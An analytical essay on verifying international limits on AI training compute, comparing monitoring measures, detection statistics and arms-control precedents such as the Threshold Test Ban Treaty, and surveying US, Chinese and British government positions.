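Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Aircraft factories also served civilian customers, and only inspectors could have told military work from civilian work. Britain refused to admit inspectors. Its stocks of war material had run so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop trusting British guarantees if inspectors saw the shortage.

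A loose cap on the largest data centers resembles the battleship limits, because verifiers don't need anyone's permission to monitor the construction of such sites by satellite. A limit of 16 chips is more like a limit on aircraft, because verifiers would have to enter ordinary buildings to enforce it.

### What a rival could learn at a data center

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what other secrets the site holds. A data center may store a model's weights, the numerical settings that training produces, and a rival who copied them would have the model without paying to train it. Learning the operator's algorithms could let a rival train a comparable model with fewer chips, which would also make the cap easier to break. The site may also hold data from customers who never agreed to a foreign inspection, and its chips may be used for intelligence analysis or military planning.

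Even a chip cluster's address is sensitive. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues permits attacks on AI hardware in some circumstances, so its register of clusters could serve as a list of targets.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that reports that look harmless individually can reveal sensitive information when combined. A series of usage totals may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages may show how reliable a country's computing would be in a crisis. A rival can also store the reports and analyze them years later with better AI. Daley wants monitoring channels that separate the compliance result from all other information and let the inspected party check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole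 monitoring system under attack by a state.

Daley also describes a feedback loop in which a government that fears spying restricts the data it provides, leaving its rival less certain about compliance. The agreement's opponents in the rival country use this uncertainty to demand more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis tools may not help, because they extract more secrets from the data as well as more evidence of cheating.

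### The measures compared

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) divides ten methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its approval, and those that need rules about hardware. The table below starts with the measures that need the least access.

| Measure | Detects | Access needed | Reveals | Available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
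| Satellite images | Large sites | None | Site size and location | Now | Small or disguised sites |
| Chip register | Missing chips | Makers' and customs records | Fleet size and suppliers | Soon, for new chips | Old and smuggled chips |
| Grid records | Steady power loads | Utility data | Ordinary firms' power use | Now | On-site generation |
| Signed location replies | Chips moved far away | Contact with each chip | Each chip's region | Now, for some chips | Stolen or forged keys |
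| Usage telemetry | Training on a chip | Chip counters | Each chip's activity | Once readings are secure | False readings |
| Site power meter | Rhythm of training | Supply cable | Timing of training runs | After full-scale tests | Smoothed power draw |
| Inspections | Missing or extra chips | Entry to the site | Layout and equipment | Almost immediately | Closed rooms, unknown sites |
| Staff reports and interviews | Hidden sites, false records | Contact with staff | Whatever staff disclose | Now, with legal protection | Fear, loyalty, false reports |
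| Network taps and re-runs | False job records | Enclosed servers, sealed room | Verdicts only, if secure | After pilot projects | Work that leaves no record |

The network taps give the deepest access with the least disclosure, but they are among the least developed measures. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), Chinese and Western researchers treat human oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure monitoring as complementary. They say all three need more research and testing before the two countries can settle on practical arrangements.

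### How detection chances combine

Suppose three measures have a 50%, 40% and 30% chance of detecting a given violation. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%, so at least one detects it 79% of the time.

A shared weakness lowers this figure. Suppose 30% of violators can avoid all three measures, perhaps because they use undeclared chips and the measures work only at declared sites. To keep the same average detection chances, the measures must catch 71%, 57% and 43% of the other violators. Together they then catch 93% of that group, but only 65% of all violators. If half of all violators can avoid all three, the combined chance is 50%, no better than the best measure alone.

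Shared weaknesses affect which measure a verifier should add next. In the example where three measures together have a 65% chance of detection, adding a fourth with a 30% chance raises the total to only 67% if it shares their weakness, but to 76% if it is independent. An engineer's report complements a power meter better than a second meter on the same cable would, because a battery that smooths the site's power draw can mislead both meters but doesn't stop the engineer from reporting.

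### What an alarm proves

The chance that an alarm means cheating depends on how common cheating was to begin with:

P = (p × d) / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

where p is the prior probability of cheating, d the detection probability and f the false-alarm rate. Take 10,000 sites, of which 1% are cheating, and a test that detects 87% of cheaters. That is the share of disguised training runs that the power tracker caught within a simulated day. The test flags 87 of the 100 cheating sites. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 10 of the 9,900 compliant sites, so an alarm means cheating about 90% of the time. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it flags 495 compliant sites, and the figure drops to about 15%.

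The prior is a matter of judgment, and governments will disagree about it, so they can apply the formula correctly and still reach different conclusions. Suppose the test with the 5% false-alarm rate flags a Chinese site. A neutral country that put the prior chance of cheating at 1% would conclude that the site was probably compliant, while officials in Washington who put it at 20% would be 81% sure of a violation.

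The absence of an alarm is also evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the test is to detect cheating. If the test with 87% detection raises no alarm, the probability of cheating falls from 1% to about 0.1%. If a satellite search has a 10% chance of finding a small hidden site, finding nothing lowers the probability only from 1% to 0.9%.

Combining measures produces more false alarms as well as more detections. The table uses the three independent measures above, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the same 1% prior chance of cheating.

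| The verifier acts when | Violations detected | Compliant sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one measure raises an alarm | 79% | 14% | 5% |
| At least two do | 35% | 0.7% | 33% |
| All three do | 6% | 0.01% | 83% |

No single alarm rule suits every response, because most operators punished after any one alarm would be innocent, and a verifier that waited for all three would almost never act. Coe and Vaynman note that false alarms make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. With one test a year and a 5% false-alarm rate, a compliant state would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years.

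### From a question to an accusation

The verifier can avoid choosing a single rule by making its response stronger as the evidence accumulates. With the test that has a 5% false-alarm rate, the first alarm raises the probability of cheating from 1% to 15%. A second, independent test that performs as well and also raises an alarm would bring it to 75%, and a third to 98%. The steps might be:

1. The verifier privately asks the operator for an explanation and sets a deadline. Many alarms will have dull causes, such as a new model that nobody had added to the list of permitted work.
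2. If the answer leaves doubt, the operator hands over records, re-runs the declared job or lets the verifier recount the chips.
3. If the doubt remains, inspectors visit, under rules that let the host cover unrelated secrets.
4. If independent kinds of evidence agree, the verifier accuses the operator or its government.

Each step should use a different kind of evidence, because repeating a flawed measurement would reproduce its error. Daley proposes that the parties decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be, such as tighter inspections or the loss of market access. Daley also points out that evidence comes too late to serve as a warning if the violator has already trained and copied a model. Under a strict cap, the operator may therefore have to switch off the suspect chips during the first step.

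Publishing evidence of another state's cheating can also make later violations harder to detect, for example by showing the violator which of its communications the accuser can read. Coe and Vaynman cite research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on states that hold such evidence.

A refusal to admit inspectors can be weak evidence of cheating, because compliant states may refuse too. Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq obstructed UN inspectors in the 1990s, mostly at presidential palaces and at offices of the agency that guarded Saddam Hussein. Inspectors had good reason to visit the agency, which was also responsible for hiding weapons programs. But Iraq also had reason to keep them out, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended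 its programs by 1996. If 90% of cheating states and 60% of compliant states would refuse a certain inspection, a refusal raises the probability that a state is cheating from 1% to only about 1.5%.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, while the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

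Suppose that seismographs recorded 100 ambiguous events a year and that ten were secret tests. Three random visits would have a 27% chance of reaching at least one test, and the four extra visits would raise that chance to 53%. Seven visits are clearly better than three, but neither number guarantees finding a test, and the calculation can't show how much risk is acceptable. Daley describes both numbers of visits as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

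Daley also draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes how politicians used real technical doubts in the debate over a nuclear test ban. A country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of the ban assumed this would be easy and treated the possibility as reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be to dig the cavity and keep it secret. The science limited what either side could plausibly argue but didn't settle the dispute.

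Negotiators over a compute cap would likewise have to decide how large a hidden run the system must detect, how quickly and with what probability. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a concealed site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. Opponents could therefore call any cap unverifiable, while supporters could reply that such a site would need more than six years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Daley suggests that before negotiations reach that point, a jointly trusted panel should test the possible ways of cheating and publish its conclusions and error ranges, but not its methods.

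### The 150-kiloton dispute

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. It is a close parallel to a cap on training runs, because each side had to estimate from indirect evidence whether the other had exceeded a number. American analysts used distant seismographs and a formula of the form

M = a + b × log₁₀(Y)

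where M is the seismic magnitude, Y the yield in kilotons and b about 0.75. The value of a depends on the rock. Analysts knew the formula best from their own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep below the site absorbs part of the seismic waves. The rock below the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, is colder and transmits the waves better, so a Soviet test registered about 0.35 units higher than an American one of the same size. Without a correction, the Nevada formula would make a 150-kiloton Soviet test look like one of about 440 kilotons.

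American officials applied a correction, but the seismologist Lynn Sykes and others argued that it was too small. In January 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation", though it conceded the evidence was ambiguous. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, concluded in 1988 that the pattern of estimated yields was consistent with Soviet compliance.

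Random error made the problem worse. Suppose that 95% of estimates fell within a factor of two of the true yield. Even without any bias, half the estimates for tests at the 150-kiloton limit would then exceed it. If a state conducted ten such tests, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one appeared to exceed 200 kilotons. If the accuser waited for an estimate above 300 kilotons, false accusations would be rare, but a 250-kiloton test would go unchallenged about 70% of the time. The two governments had foreseen part of this problem and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

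The treaty also required the two sides to exchange data on their test sites' geology and on the yields of some past tests, which would have reduced the bias. But they had to do so only when they ratified it, and the United States delayed ratification partly because of doubts about verification. In 1988, each side measured a test at the other's site with instruments close to the explosion. In 1990, they agreed on a new verification protocol and the treaty came into force.

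The same two kinds of error can affect estimates of computation. A power meter's random errors matter less over a long run, but a wrong conversion from energy to FLOP could make a compliant operator look like a cheater. To reduce this risk, the parties could run the same job of known size on each other's chips, with both sides' meters recording it. The nuclear example suggests doing this before ratification.

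### How far the nuclear comparison holds

In some ways, a nuclear test was easier to monitor than a training run. It sent a signal across the border within minutes that the host could not turn off. A training run lasts for months and gives off little signal, and its clearest traces are in power, network and company records that the host controls. A yield limit also remained effective over the years, unlike a fixed FLOP threshold.

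AI chips are also more closely tied to civilian life than nuclear tests were. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines how such ties affect arms control. Daley, drawing on their work, contrasts missile silos, which are large and easy to recognize, with fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large data center falls between the two, because it is easy to recognize but can switch between permitted and prohibited work without any outward change.

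The other big difference is how much a cheater could gain. By the 1970s, each superpower had thousands of warheads, so one test above the limit could not have decided the rivalry. Some governments may believe that a lead in AI would be permanent. That belief would make G, the gain from cheating, much larger in Coe and Vaynman's formula, so an agreement would need a much higher probability of detection to work. Daley therefore treats nuclear history as a guide to verification methods rather than as evidence that the rivals will want restraint.

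On the other hand, a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, and a verifier can re-run a sample of old computing jobs, which was never possible with nuclear explosions. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* concludes that, with enough preparation, the difficulties of verifying AI agreements would be no greater than those nuclear verifiers have managed. The preparation includes affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and a partial inspection system that governments could expand quickly once they wanted to. Rival governments do not yet have a way to check hardware that they all trust, so the conclusion is still a forecast.

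### Can inspectors replace new technology?

The guest commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, in AI Frontiers, argues that a slowdown does not have to wait for better devices. It proposes whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors could read, but not change, the companies' internal messages, work logs, code and chip telemetry. They could also question employees and use AI to search the records for violations. The commentary says most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so much of the data exists.

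Letting inspectors search a company's files would help most with a share cap, because someone has to read the code to judge whether a project counts as capabilities research. It would also expose nearly everything the company wants to hide. The commentary argues that AI companies' secrets leak anyway, through job changes, spies and hackers. If so, openness would do less harm than it seems. But an inspector who can search every file learns more than a spy who steals some of them, and the leading country would lose more than its rivals.

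The commentary compares the scheme to the inspections that counted warheads in Siberia and North Dakota. That precedent supports letting inspectors count chips, but reading a company's code is closer to studying a warhead's design, which the host could cover up during those visits.

Allied inspectors had much deeper access when they supervised Germany's disarmament, including its civil aviation, after the First World War. Coe and Vaynman report that both Britain and France thought the supervision worked. But Germany had little choice because it had lost the war, and Britain later refused permanent inspections of its own forces. Human inspectors can evidently replace a lot of technology where a state has to admit them, but neither the United States nor China has to.

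### Does hidden compute make a cap unverifiable?

Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for even after an investigation. Inspecting whole labs would not find them. The commentary relies mainly on audits of chip makers to reveal these chips, but the audits would leave gaps in the record of old chips.

Coe and Vaynman argue that monitors can sometimes prove the absence of a violation. Enough inspectors could have watched every possible weapons site in Iraq, they say, for much less than the war cost. Watching every site would be harder with AI chips, which can run in far more kinds of building. But their model requires only enough detection to make cheating not worth the risk, rather than certainty. Daley accepts that nobody will prove the absence of cheating, and similarly wants a system that detects consequential cheating early enough for the other side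 to respond.

A few hundred hidden chips could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP within months, so hidden compute is a decisive objection to a limit that low, but a much weaker one to a limit of 10^27 FLOP.

### Will states grant the access?

Coe and Vaynman's evidence suggests that states usually refuse intrusive monitoring but sometimes accept it when the procedure changes. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realized that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have given Soviet inspectors the same access to American factories. In the second round of talks, the United States proposed continuous inspection of one production facility, with a sensor that identified banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. The negotiators accepted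 that some violations might go undetected, and the talks produced the INF Treaty.

The AI counterpart of that sensor would be something like Cankaya's sealed room. An article in Lawfare argues that cryptographic techniques could likewise let the United States and China check each other's compliance with a treaty without revealing secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes doing the confidential checks with special-purpose hardware in each side's data centers, plus a data center that both sides have verified. But it predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

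Coe and Vaynman mention two other ways to ease the trade-off. Better satellites could reduce the need for access, as they did for the 1972 missile limits, though they are unlikely to reveal what a chip is computing. A neutral inspectorate could receive the sensitive information and report only whether a state is complying, but both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep spies out.

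### What governments have said

Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered the access a compute cap would need. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of the September dialogue and incident channel, but the quoted passages do not mention verification. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that access and verification are among the issues that could derail talks between the two countries.

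President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while President Xi Jinping has said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). A week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had refused to cooperate with China on AI safety and had announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the presidents' November agreement on military decisions will work.

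In an interview quoted in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too, and that doubt about a rival is the central problem verification has to address.

Britain has gone furthest in calling for outside checks. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed four "guardrails" for an international agreement, including one that would let independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks of their AI. Burnham wants the G20 countries to adopt the guardrails in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The government's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the next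 G20 meeting, in Miami.

The announcement does not mention a compute cap, chip counts or inspections by rival states. Checks on how a company manages risk could still establish a right for outsiders to enter AI companies and examine their records. Baker recommends building this sort of partial system early, though it would do little for a rival government that did not also trust the experts.
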